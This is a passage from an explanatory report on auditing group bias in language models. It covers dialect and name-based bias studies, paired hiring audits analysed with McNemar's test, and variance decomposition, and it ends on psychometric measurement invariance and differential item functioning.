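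A retest published in August 2026 makes a single fixed preference less likely. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both dialects, pairing both versions of each problem with the same correct answer. Eight models' average scores differed with the dialect of the question, but the direction depended on the task. Answers to algorithm problems scored higher with standard English questions, while answers to logic and planning problems scored higher with African American English ones. All the differences were small. In one family of models, the average gap changed direction after instruction tuning, from 0.41 points in favour of standard English to 0.19 points in favour of African American English.

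Part of each gap may also have no effect on what a language model learns. The formula above depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt would not change the result. Yang compared the same answer under two different prompts, so each gap may include an offset of this kind.

### Rules in plain language

Developers also state their targets in public documents. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models. Anthropic also uses it in training, so it both describes the intended target and forms part of the written one. Anthropic wants Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed" and to be seen as fair "by people across the political spectrum", according to a passage quoted in the commentary *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*.

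OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists a rule called "Uphold fairness" in the February 2025 version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganised the document around underlying values. Mowshowitz (2026) lists five in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*: to be faithful to human intent, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, facilitate human agency, and act with care.

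Fairness is not one of the five, but faithfulness to intent is relevant to it. OpenAI warns in the new Spec against a model that "follows instructions only literally" and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Suppose the company in the screening example tells a model to choose the people its recruiters would have chosen. Under these principles, the model should presumably point out that the recruiters held group B to a higher standard, and leave the decision to the company. The model would then have some responsibility for noticing a specification failure.

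Affirmative action shows how much a specification can leave undecided. Suppose an employer wants a screening model to choose, among equally able applicants, those from a group it has rarely hired. People would disagree about whether this is a remedy for past discrimination or is itself discrimination. In its October 2025 Spec, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) gave two acceptable replies to a user who asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action. One declines to give an opinion and offers to present several, and the other summarises both sides. A developer could also instruct the model to argue against affirmative action.

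Those rules can work in a conversation, but a screening model has to choose between people. "Unbiased and even-handed" could mean ignoring group membership or correcting for past exclusion. Two companies could train models on that same phrase and get different selection rates, and each could defend its result as unbiased and even-handed.

The new Spec also changes how OpenAI classifies failures. Mowshowitz notes that the old version listed "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" as separate sources of risk, which is close to the distinction between a wrong target and unreliability. The new version groups both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, which is useful in practice for group bias because the two kinds of failure need different fixes.

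A model can behave badly even when its rules are good. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

### Prejudice that appears only indirectly

Some models reject prejudice when asked about it but still treat people differently when the cues to their group are subtle. Two lines of research, both adapted from psychology and linguistics, have documented this pattern.

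In a matched-guise experiment, people listen to recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. Without mentioning race, they showed a model a tweet in African American English or in standard English and had it predict what the writer was like. They ran the test both with pairs of tweets that had the same meaning and with pairs that didn't.

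For each trait, the researchers compared the model's probability for it after the two kinds of text. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after a tweet in African American English and 1% after the standard version, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. A positive average over many tweets means the model associates the trait with African American English.

The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4. The traits that the models associated with speakers of African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in surveys of Americans that began in 1933. When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, the traits were much more positive, particularly for models tuned on human feedback. The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said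 or written, the models convicted about 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of speakers of standard English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for about 28% of speakers of African American English and 23% of speakers of standard English.

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; later version in *PNAS*, 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues studied how models associate groups with words. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and faces when two categories share a response key. Response times would mean little for a language model, so they gave models two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words to assign to them, such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen".

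Bai and colleagues calculated the share of each name's words that fitted the stereotype, added the two shares and subtracted 1. Suppose a model gives John six work words and two home words, and gives Sara two work words and six home words. Three-quarters of each name's words fit the stereotype, so the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype. The researchers tested eight models that had been tuned by their developers to avoid prejudice. They found widespread bias on 21 stereotypes concerning race, gender, religion and health.

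A learning failure would explain both results. A developer who wants a model to treat groups equally will probably train it on examples in which prejudice is easy to see, and most of those name a group. At least two rules fit such examples: "treat people alike whatever their group" and "do not speak ill of a group that the prompt names". These rules lead to different answers when the only sign of a person's group is a dialect or a first name. The model that learned to select for unbroken employment went wrong in the same way.

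Shah and colleagues' criterion also requires that the model was capable of doing better. *Could you be wrong* (2025) provides some evidence that it was. ChatGPT produced stereotyped associations in a test like Bai and colleagues', but immediately pointed out the bias when asked in a follow-up prompt whether it could be wrong. However, the raters may have penalised only visible prejudice, in which case the written target was incomplete and the failure was one of specification. Checking this would require the training data, which companies seldom publish.

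### How well the pattern has held up

The direct and indirect tests in earlier comparisons differed in content as well as in how openly they asked about bias, which may have weakened those comparisons. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) addressed this by giving models an association test and then having them assess their own answers, so that both measures concerned the same groups. It found mild stereotypes in the self-assessments and strong ones in the associations.

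*Aligning to What?* (2025) repeated the dialect test in a study of training on human feedback. Unlike the models in the earlier test, all of its models also produced unfavourable traits when the prompt named African Americans openly. They had not learned even the narrow rule against speaking ill of a named group, so "polite in public, prejudiced in private" does not describe language models in general.

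The format of the question also affects bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of equivalent tweets, either one at a time or in pairs, with or without a dialect label. The bias was greater in the paired comparisons. An employer who has a model rank two applicants together may therefore see more bias than one who has it score each application separately. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering reduces implicit bias in some cases but not all.

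Weaker ability with a dialect may explain part of what looks like prejudice. Yang found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, still solved fewer reasoning problems when the problems were worded in African American English. In tests on smaller open models, the dialect lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while translation into another language or random typing errors lowered it by at most 1.2 points. A model that understands an applicant's letter less well might rate the applicant lower even if it has no rule about dialect.

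The association tests are also hard to interpret, because psychologists have long disputed what the Implicit Association Test measures in people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* notes that its results correlate only weakly with people's stated attitudes. One view is that associations mostly reflect regularities in a person's surroundings. Even simple models of word meaning acquire human-like associations from ordinary text. So a model that assigns "kitchen" to Sara may have learned how people write about women without learning to disadvantage them. Bai and colleagues anticipated this objection and added a test in which the model makes decisions about two people. The word associations predicted those decisions better than an older method based on a model's internal representations of words.

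### Can "wrong target" explain any bad result?

Critics can object that attributing biased output to a wrong target explains nothing, because someone can describe a target that matches whatever a model does. For example, if a model rejects 80 able people by chance, its decisions perfectly match the target "reject these 80 people".

The diagnosis becomes informative when an auditor names a target before the test and uses it to predict new decisions. For example, an auditor might suspect that the screening model selects for unbroken employment. The auditor can collect new applications from able people in both groups, half of them with career gaps. If the suspicion is right, the model will reject the people with gaps from both groups and treat the groups alike when their records are alike. If it accepts most people with gaps from group A and rejects most of those from group B, this target does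 not explain the difference.

Other findings would count against a wrong target of any kind. If the gap disappears when the company asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, random variation caused it. If training on more cases with the same kind of label shrinks the gap, the label did not cause the part that disappeared. More cases removed part of the gap in Chen and colleagues' census model. It is also hard to attribute a preference to one fixed target if it changes direction between topics, as in Yang's study, or between model generations, as in some hiring tests, though each model could still have its own target.

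If bias comes from a specification failure, the model should match its written target about equally well for both groups but depart from the intended target more for one of them. The health-care algorithm meets both conditions, because at a given score the two groups had similar costs but different levels of illness. Nobody has yet shown that the reward models meet the first condition. To test it, researchers would have raters compare answers in the two dialects and check whether the models' scores match the raters' choices.

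Both predictions depend on somebody knowing the intended target. The health systems had a stated purpose, to find patients with complex needs, and researchers could measure illness separately from cost. If a company decides what it intended only after seeing the results, it can call any unwelcome difference a specification failure and any welcome one a success. An employer using a hiring model would therefore have to settle its position on affirmative action before the audit, because the same selection rates could be a failure under one policy and the intended result under another.

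## How can a consistent preference be told from scatter?

Company records rarely show whether a screening model penalises people for their group, because real applicants from two groups also differ in things like schooling and work history. A paired audit removes those differences by submitting two copies of one application that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and comparing the decisions. If the model advances one copy and rejects the other, the pair is called discordant.

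One discordant pair is weak evidence of a preference, because a model with unsteady answers will sometimes accept one copy and reject the other whatever the names. If the chance of a yes is *p* for both copies, the model accepts only the first with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and only the second with the same probability. This is true even if *p* varies between applicants. Over many pairs, scatter therefore produces about as many split decisions in favour of one group as the other, while a preference produces more in favour of one group.

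### Counting flips in each direction

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired audit of 14 language models from eight companies. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The names came from lists that economists had compiled for field experiments that sent made-up applications to real employers. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

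GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from May 2023, treated both candidates alike in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, it said yes to only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. It therefore said yes to White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often, a difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs.

If scatter alone had caused the flips, about 698 would have gone each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

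χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* and *c* are the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction, and subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. For GPT-3.5, the result is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance produces a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, and a value near 186 practically never. The formula leaves out pairs with matching decisions because they do not show which name the model favours.

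The test treats the pairs as independent, although each job posting appears in four of them. Gao and colleagues checked this by resampling whole postings, and estimated GPT-3.5's gap at between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

| Model | Only White name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gap in points (+ favours White names) | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
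| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 47 |

GPT-oss-120b had twice as many discordant pairs as GPT-3.5, but they split almost evenly, so they show no sign of a preference. Gemma-4-31B had the fewest discordant pairs of any model, but a clear majority of them favoured Black names.

### Flips that cancel

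Even for GPT-3.5, 63% of the discordant pairs cancel out, because the 443 that favoured Black names offset 443 of those that favoured White names.

These cancelling flips may be consistent responses to particular names rather than noise. Gao and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, a setting at which a model gives its most probable answer instead of drawing one at random, so in principle the same application always gets the same decision. Flips can still go both ways because each pair contains two particular names. A model might steadily favour one White name over most Black names and steadily disfavour another, and these preferences could balance out by race.

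Temperature zero does not always make a model repeatable. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran unchanged medical cases on models that recommend treatment. At temperature zero, three of four models run on their own computer never changed a decision, but a model accessed through a company's servers gave different decisions in 22 of 960 comparisons. Gao and colleagues scored each candidate only once, so their counts cannot separate the effects of names from this noise.

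Repeating the same application separates a consistent preference from scatter. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise résumés under names from eight groups defined by race and gender, and ran each version twice. When changing the name shifted the tone of a summary's evaluation unusually far, rerunning the résumé under the same name also produced an unusually large shift in 72% to 88% of cases. Most of the large shifts that followed a name change were therefore in summaries that were unstable even without one.

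Auditors can also use more than one name per group, so that a result doesn't depend on a single name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two names per group and gave both members of a pair the same random seed, a number that fixes a model's random draws. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses five names per group and recalculates its results with each name left out in turn. If a gap disappears when one name is left out, that name probably caused it, not the group.

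### The change of direction after 2023

GPT-3.5 was the only model in the hiring audit that favoured White names, and the only one from 2023. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

The gender gap changed direction too. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a separate audit of 22 models and 70 professions that also found a preference for women in nearly all of them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) argue in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that the format of the question matters as much as the name, which may explain why not every audit agrees.

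Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align models after initial training first pushed them past neutrality towards minority names, and that better methods later brought them back. OpenAI's models fit that sequence, with a gap of +2.12 points in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and no significant gap in 2026. But the study compared finished models and did not vary their training, so the explanation is a hypothesis. It rests on a single model from 2023, and the newest model in the audit, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, still favoured Black names by 1.60 points.

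The paper also cites a positive correlation between the race and gender gaps as a sign that one mechanism shifted both. But without GPT-3.5, the published gaps are almost uncorrelated across the 12 remaining models with both results (*r* is about −0.07).

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't identify the type of failure. A paired audit can show that a preference exists, but a specification failure and a learning failure would produce the same discordant pairs.

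### What a count of flips can miss

Many audits report only how often a decision changes when the group signal changes. This flip rate is a poor guide to preference. If a model accepts each of 1,000 borderline applications half the time under either name, its decision will flip in about 500 pairs, 250 each way. If it instead accepts applications 60% of the time under one name and 50% under the other, it will still flip about 500 pairs, but 300 will go one way and 200 the other. The flip rate is the same in both cases, but McNemar's statistic rises from about zero to nearly 20.

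Bellibatlu and colleagues give a formula for how often a yes-or-no decision should flip when the name in a prompt is swapped. The expected flip rate is the rate at which the decision changes on an identical rerun, averaged over the two names, plus the square of the difference the name makes to the probability of a yes. A difference of 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01 to the flip rate. Across six models, they found that decisions changed on an identical rerun between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time. A flip rate within that range could be pure noise or could hide a real preference.

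Counting the direction of differences can miss consistent preferences, because opposite preferences can cancel out. A model that favours White names for management jobs and Black names for warehouse jobs may show no overall gap. An auditor can check for this by grouping the pairs by type of job, provided they choose the groups before seeing the results.

Scatter can also make a preference harder to detect. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 16 models pass sentence in Chinese criminal cases and changed details such as the defendant's sex. The models whose sentences changed most often showed fewer statistically significant biases, and raising the temperature reduced the number further. Finding no significant bias in an inconsistent model is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair. Young and Matthews found no racial or sex difference in pain care that was consistent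 across models, but their first experiment could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid prescriptions.

A significant McNemar result can also mislead, because the even split assumes that answers are equally unsteady for both groups. In the first version of the screening example, random errors affected only group B. If an auditor submits each of that group's 300 applications twice, labelled once as group A and once as group B, the model will reject only the group B copy for about 80 able applicants and accept only the group B copy for about 20 who cannot do the job. The split is 80 to 20 and the statistic is about 35, although the model selects only for ability.

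The auditor could tell a preference from scatter by looking at able and unable applicants separately. A preference against group B would lower its acceptance rate among both, whereas extra scatter would lower it among the able and raise it among the unable. This requires matching people on the construct (here, ability), which psychometric tests try to do. The published totals for GPT-3.5 do not settle the matter. It said yes to 91% of candidates, so even if its answers were merely more erratic for Black names, nearly all of the errors would be lost interviews, as they would be under a preference.

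Scatter does not always mean that the target is sound. In the medical study, the main model's least stable decision was whether to advise caution about a controlled drug, which changed in 17.9% of reruns. The researchers had given the model no criteria for that decision. They note that it may have interpreted a vague request differently each time, in which case clearer instructions would be the natural remedy.

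Group differences can also turn into scatter when models score a summary instead of the full résumé. When Nghiem and colleagues had two models score the original résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When the same models saw only the evaluative sentence of a summary, those group differences almost disappeared, but each candidate's scores varied more across eight different names. They differed by two or more points on a ten-point scale in 14.0% of cases for one model, up from 5.4%, and in 20.6% for the other, up from 8.1%. An audit that checked only for a favoured group would have missed this increase.

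Long written answers can't be counted as yes or no. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead break each answer into separate claims and measure how many of them another answer supports, in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*. They then test whether answers for two different groups resemble each other less than answers for the same group do. Ten answers per group give 100 comparisons between groups and 90 within them. The test treats the comparisons as independent, although each answer appears in 19 of them, so it may overstate how certain a difference is.

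### Thirty-six versions of one complaint

Priest's study of consumer complaints measured preference and scatter in the same decisions. It used 36 writing styles, covering every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. Each style has two wordings, one from each of two rewriting models. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev decided on a remedy. Jev is a "System One" model, which returns a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026, *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*).

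Priest registered the main predictions in advance and tested them once on the held-back complaints. The study has no correct answers to compare the results with. The prompt included the rate at which companies had reported paying money, about 3%, but nobody had judged whether those companies responded properly. The styles are also a language model's imitation of how groups write, so they may exaggerate or miss real differences.

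Jev's probabilities made it possible to compare several kinds of change on one scale. The distance between two answers is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. If the probabilities of the three remedies move from 70%, 25% and 5% to 65%, 28% and 7%, the distance is 0.05.

| What changed between the two answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text scored again) | 0.021 |
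| Order of the options reversed | 0.058 |
| Wording, with the same style | 0.091 |
| Wording and style | 0.092 |

A new wording in the same style moved Jev's answer almost exactly as far as a new wording in a different style.

The gaps between groups were correspondingly small. GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap in monetary remedies on the new complaints, favouring college-educated styles over high-school ones by 0.47 percentage points. It awarded money in only 8.6% of its decisions, so high-school styles received it about 5% less often. Individual decisions varied much more. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% with Jev. With GPT-5-mini, 22.9% of complaints received money in some of the 36 styles but not in others.

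Both results can be true because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the group gap. Suppose 1,000 complaints each have one college-educated and one high-school version, and 38 of the pairs are discordant. If those pairs split 21 to 17, the gap is 0.4 points and McNemar's statistic is only about 0.2. Priest could detect gaps of this size because each complaint had 18 versions in each group, which averaged out much of the effect of wording.

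The systems did respond to the text. Priest added a documented and costly bank error to the complaints in one set of edits, and made the problem the customer's own mistake in another. Depending on the system, the difference in remedy between the two sets was 49 to 387 times as large as the system's biggest style gap.

### Dividing up the variation

To estimate how much of the variation came from style, Priest used variance components, a method that splits the total variance among the things that changed. Suppose Jev gives one complaint these probabilities of a monetary remedy:

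| | Higher-status style | Lower-status style |
|---|---|---|
| First rewriting model | 13% | 11% |
| Second rewriting model | 9% | 7% |

The average is 10%. Texts from the first rewriting model are 2 points above it and texts from the second are 2 points below. Higher-status texts are 1 point above the average and lower-status texts are 1 below. The variance is the average squared distance from 10%, which is 2² + 1² = 5, and style accounts for one fifth of it. If the second model's 9% and 7% were swapped, style would account for none of the variance, because higher-status texts would do better than lower-status ones with the first model but worse with the second. The method would then attribute that fifth of the variance to the particular wordings.

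Priest applied this idea to 432,000 scores from Jev, covering every combination of complaint, style, rewriting model and option order. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47% of the variation among versions of the same complaint. Another 39% came mostly from the particular wording, and 12% came from option order and random noise. Style effects shared by both rewriting models accounted for 1.6%. Nearly all of that differed from complaint to complaint, and a uniform preference for certain styles accounted for about 0.04% of the variation.

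These shares depend partly on the design. The 47% exists only because two models rewrote the complaints, which would not happen to a real complainant. Without it, style's share would be about 3%. The 39% may also include style effects that appeared with only one of the rewriting models, since each model wrote one text per style. The analysis covers only Jev.

### Giving every complaint the same style

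GPT-4o-mini's gaps seemed to follow how people wrote more than what they said. Vocabulary, grammar, politeness and similar features accounted for about four to seven times as much of its education and status gaps as relevant content did. If writing style caused the gaps, rewriting every complaint in the same style should remove them.

Priest tested this on 500 complaints, each written in all 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the 18,000 texts in plain, neutral and polite English, with events in chronological order. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then decided on remedies again. On a scale where no action scores 0, a non-monetary remedy 1 and money 2, GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell by 94%, from 0.031 to 0.002, and its status gap fell by 87%, from 0.024 to 0.003. Both systems remained about as sensitive to the facts as before.

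The improvement was smaller for money alone. The education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, but the status gap fell only from 0.80 to 0.42. A repeat on 100 complaints, with all decisions made on the same day, was too small to confirm the reductions.

The same treatment reversed two gaps with Jev. Before the rewriting, Jev slightly favoured older and college-educated styles, by 0.015 and 0.008 on the same scale. Afterwards, it favoured younger and high-school styles by 0.012 and 0.007. The standardised texts kept some of the original differences in vocabulary, but the trial does not show why the direction changed.

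Rewriting complaints in the standard style did not make individual decisions more consistent. The average difference between two versions of a complaint went from 0.147 to 0.138 with GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance, and stayed about the same with Jev. Priest suggests this is because a standardised text is just one more wording, so decisions that depend on wording still depend on it. Rewriting each text in three standard styles and averaging the outcomes reduced this scatter by 18% to 19%. Part of that reduction is automatic, because an average of three decisions varies less than a single decision. When a majority vote of the three decisions determined whether to pay money, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement between versions fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could again be chance.

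GPT-4o-mini therefore had both a preference and unsteady decisions, and a treatment that reduced the preference left the unsteadiness largely in place. The dependence on incidental wording is a reliability failure. The preference for educated writing needs another explanation, because the prompt asked for a fair and impartial assessment of the evidence. Raters may have rewarded polished prose when OpenAI trained the model, or the model may have learned to treat polish as a sign of a good case without being rewarded for it. Priest's trial changed only the complaints, so it cannot show which happened.

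## What do measurement invariance and differential item functioning test?

In a paired audit, the two candidates are equally able because the auditor wrote both applications, but real applicants may differ in ability. If a model advances 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the model may be biased, or a larger share of group A may be able to do the job. To separate these explanations, an auditor has to compare people from the two groups who are equal on the construct, here ability.

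Suppose a model advances 20% of applicants with low ability, 50% of those with middling ability and 80% of those with high ability, whatever their group. Group A has 50 low, 100 middling and 150 high applicants, and group B has 150, 100 and 50. The model then advances 180 people from group A and 120 from group B because the groups differ in ability. Wells (2021), in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, calls a difference between groups in the construct itself, here ability, "impact". Impact may come from an injustice elsewhere, such as worse schools, but the model did not create it.

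Wells compares a biased test to an instrument for measuring perimeters that gives higher readings for rectangles than for circles of the same perimeter. Someone could check the perimeters with a better instrument, but ability has no such gold standard. Auditors have to estimate it from fallible scores, which causes most of the technical difficulty.

### The definition and the equation

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, uses a definition of measurement invariance that he credits to a 1989 paper by another psychometrician, Mellenbergh. A score is invariant if

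*F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*)

where *x* is the score, *w* the person's level on the construct, *v* the person's group and *F* the distribution of scores. In other words, once someone knows how able an applicant is, learning the applicant's group does not help to predict the score. The condition covers the scatter of the scores as well as their average. It applies to one grouping at a time, and Meredith warns that a test can be invariant between men and women but not between narrower groups, such as older and younger women.

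To test the condition, psychometricians usually assume that scores follow a straight line:

score = intercept_g + loading_g × construct + residual_g

The letter g means that each group may have its own value. The intercept is the expected score of a person whose level on the construct is zero. The loading is the number of points that each unit of the construct adds. The residual is everything else that affects a person's score. It averages zero, but its variance may differ between groups. If a model scores applications out of 100, with an intercept of 5 and a loading of 10 for group A, an applicant from that group with an ability of 7 has an expected score of 75.

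With only one score per applicant, nobody can tell a lower intercept from lower ability, because both reduce the group's average. Several scores make the distinction possible. Suppose the model rates each application on five criteria, all with a loading of 10. Group B averages 3 points less than group A on four of them and 8 points less on the fifth, clarity of writing. A real difference of 0.3 units in ability would lower all five averages by 3 points. The other 5 points on writing must come from a lower intercept for group B. (If the model took points off group B on every criterion, this reasoning would mistake the penalty for lower ability.)

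Researchers estimate the loadings from how closely the criteria vary together within a group. The covariance of two criteria equals the product of their loadings and the variance of ability. The part of a criterion's variance that ability does not explain is its residual variance. Covariances contain no information about intercepts, so Meredith insists that researchers model the averages too.

### Four levels of invariance

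Psychometricians test for equality in four steps, and each step adds a requirement to the one before:

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores reflect which construct | The scores measure different things in the two groups |
| Weak | Loadings | Equally able people get different average scores, by an amount that changes with ability |
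| Strong, or scalar | Intercepts | Equally able people get different average scores, by the same amount at every level |
| Strict | Residual variances | Scores are less reliable for one group |

If group B's loading is 9 instead of 10, a group B applicant with an ability of 2 loses 2 points and one with an ability of 7 loses 7. If the loading is the same but group B's intercept is 2.5 instead of 5, everyone in group B loses 2.5 points. If only the residual variance is larger in group B, applicants there lose nothing on average, but their scores vary more around what their ability predicts.

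Even so, extra scatter can keep able people from getting a job. Suppose the company interviews everyone who scores at least 70, and the residuals are normally distributed. The table compares group A with two versions of group B, one with a lower intercept and one whose residuals have twice the standard deviation.

| | Intercept | Standard deviation of residual | Chance of interview at ability 7 | Chance of interview at ability 6 |
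|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 | 5 | 84% | 16% |
| Group B, lower intercept | 2.5 | 5 | 69% | 7% |
| Group B, more scatter | 5 | 10 | 69% | 31% |

An auditor who looked only at applicants with an ability of 7 would find the same 15-point shortfall in both versions. As in a paired audit, the auditor could tell the versions apart by looking at less able applicants, because at an ability of 6 a lower intercept reduces the chance of an interview and more scatter raises it.

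The same equation can therefore represent both explanations of a biased model. A wrong target produces a consistent penalty, which appears as a lower intercept, while random errors produce a larger residual variance. Like a paired audit, the equation does not show whether a penalty came from prejudiced labels or from a wrong rule learned from sound labels.

Unequal loadings are harder to classify. If a model cannot interpret the certificates of many people in group B, it may give them all middling scores, so each unit of ability adds less to the score. That would be a reliability failure. But a model could also give group B less credit for the same ability because it learned from recruiters who discounted the group's achievements.

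### Is unequal residual variance only noise?

Researchers disagree about whether the strict level is necessary. Meredith considers it essential when people use scores to make decisions. He defines selection as fair only if equally qualified people have the same chance of being chosen, and the last row of the table breaks that rule. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) reports that the strong level is generally accepted as enough in practice, because equally able people then have the same expected score.

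Some who hold that view treat any remaining difference in residual variance as only a difference in reliability. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) reject this reading in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance and Updating the Practice of Multi-group*. Following earlier psychometricians, they argue that a residual usually mixes random fluctuation with steady influences the researcher left out. If residual variances differ, one of these influences may be affecting one group more than the other.

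An auditor can separate the two parts of a language model's residual by having the model score the same application repeatedly, which is rarely practical with a person sitting an exam. In the table, the residual variance is 25 in group A and 100 in the scattered version of group B. If repeated scores of one group B application also have a variance of about 100, the model is erratic. If their variance is only 25, the other 75 comes from consistent reactions to particular applications. These might reflect a reliability failure, such as misreading unfamiliar certificates, or a learning failure, such as penalising career gaps that are more common among some members of group B than others.

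*Weak measurement invariance with respect to unmeasured variables* (2003) proves that, if strict invariance holds between two groups, a researcher can rule out some unmeasured variables as sources of bias in comparing the groups. The researcher must know that these variables are statistically related to group membership or to the construct.

### How often scores pass

To run the tests, a researcher fits the equation to both groups at once, first letting the values differ between the groups, then forcing the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and finally the residual variances. If a restriction makes the equation fit the data much worse, that level of invariance fails.

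Wu and colleagues tested measurement invariance in the mathematics scores of eighth-grade pupils from the international TIMSS study of 1999, comparing all 21 pairs of seven countries. Every pair passed the configural test and 19 had equal loadings, but only seven had equal intercepts. Those seven also had equal residual variances. None of the 12 pairs that compared Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United States with Japan, Korea or Taiwan had equal intercepts, so differences in their average scores could be partly a product of the test.

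Intercepts were thus the most common point of failure, and they are also what researchers most often neglect to test. Wu and colleagues cite a review from 2000 in which 99% of applied psychology studies had tested loadings but only 12% had tested intercepts. An auditor who tested loadings but not intercepts would miss a constant penalty against one group.

The result also depends on how much loss of fit is allowed. Wu and colleagues allowed a small drop in an index of fit. A conventional significance test would have rejected equal intercepts for all 21 pairs, while a common rule of thumb would have accepted them for 19. Significance tests reject smaller differences as samples grow. Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, points out that exact invariance requires a difference of zero, which almost never occurs in real data, so with enough people every question would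 fail. He recommends judging whether a difference is large enough to matter for the purpose of the scores.

### From scores back to ability

An employer sees scores and has to infer ability, which reverses the direction of the definition of invariance. Sočan shows that two people with the same total score can differ in expected ability even when strong invariance holds:

expected ability = (1 − *ω*) × group average + *ω* × ability indicated by the score

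Here *ω* (omega) is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the construct. The less reliable the scores are, the more the best estimate of a person's ability moves towards the group's average. Suppose both groups have an average ability of 5, and one applicant from each group has a score that indicates an ability of 8. If omega is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, the expected ability is 7.7 for the applicant from group A and 6.8 for the applicant from group B.

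Scatter therefore gives applicants from both groups a reason to complain. An able applicant from group B is less likely to reach the cut-off than an equally able one from group A. But of two applicants with the same high score, the one from group A is probably more able. Making group B's scores more reliable would address both complaints, whereas moving the cut-off would ease one and worsen the other.

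A difference in average ability matters less when the scores are reliable. If omega were 0.9 in both groups and group B's average were 4 instead of 5, the expected abilities would be 7.7 and 7.6.

### Testing one question at a time

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single question. *A DIF Primer* (2003), from ETS, the US testing organisation that developed much of the method, defines it for people of "approximately equal knowledge and skill". For an automated screen, the questions could be 20 yes-or-no judgements the model makes about each application, such as whether the applicant has solved similar problems before. The auditor uses the number of yeses as a rough measure of ability and compares people from the two groups who have similar totals.

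DIF is uniform if the question favours the same group to a similar degree at every level of ability. It is non-uniform if the advantage grows, shrinks or switches to the other group as ability rises.

The table gives invented results for one question, with 100 people from each group at each level. Psychometricians would call B the focal group, meaning the group they are concerned about, and A the reference group, used for comparison.

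| Matched level | Yes, reference group | Yes, focal group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 12 | 1.83 |
| Middle | 50 | 36 | 1.78 |
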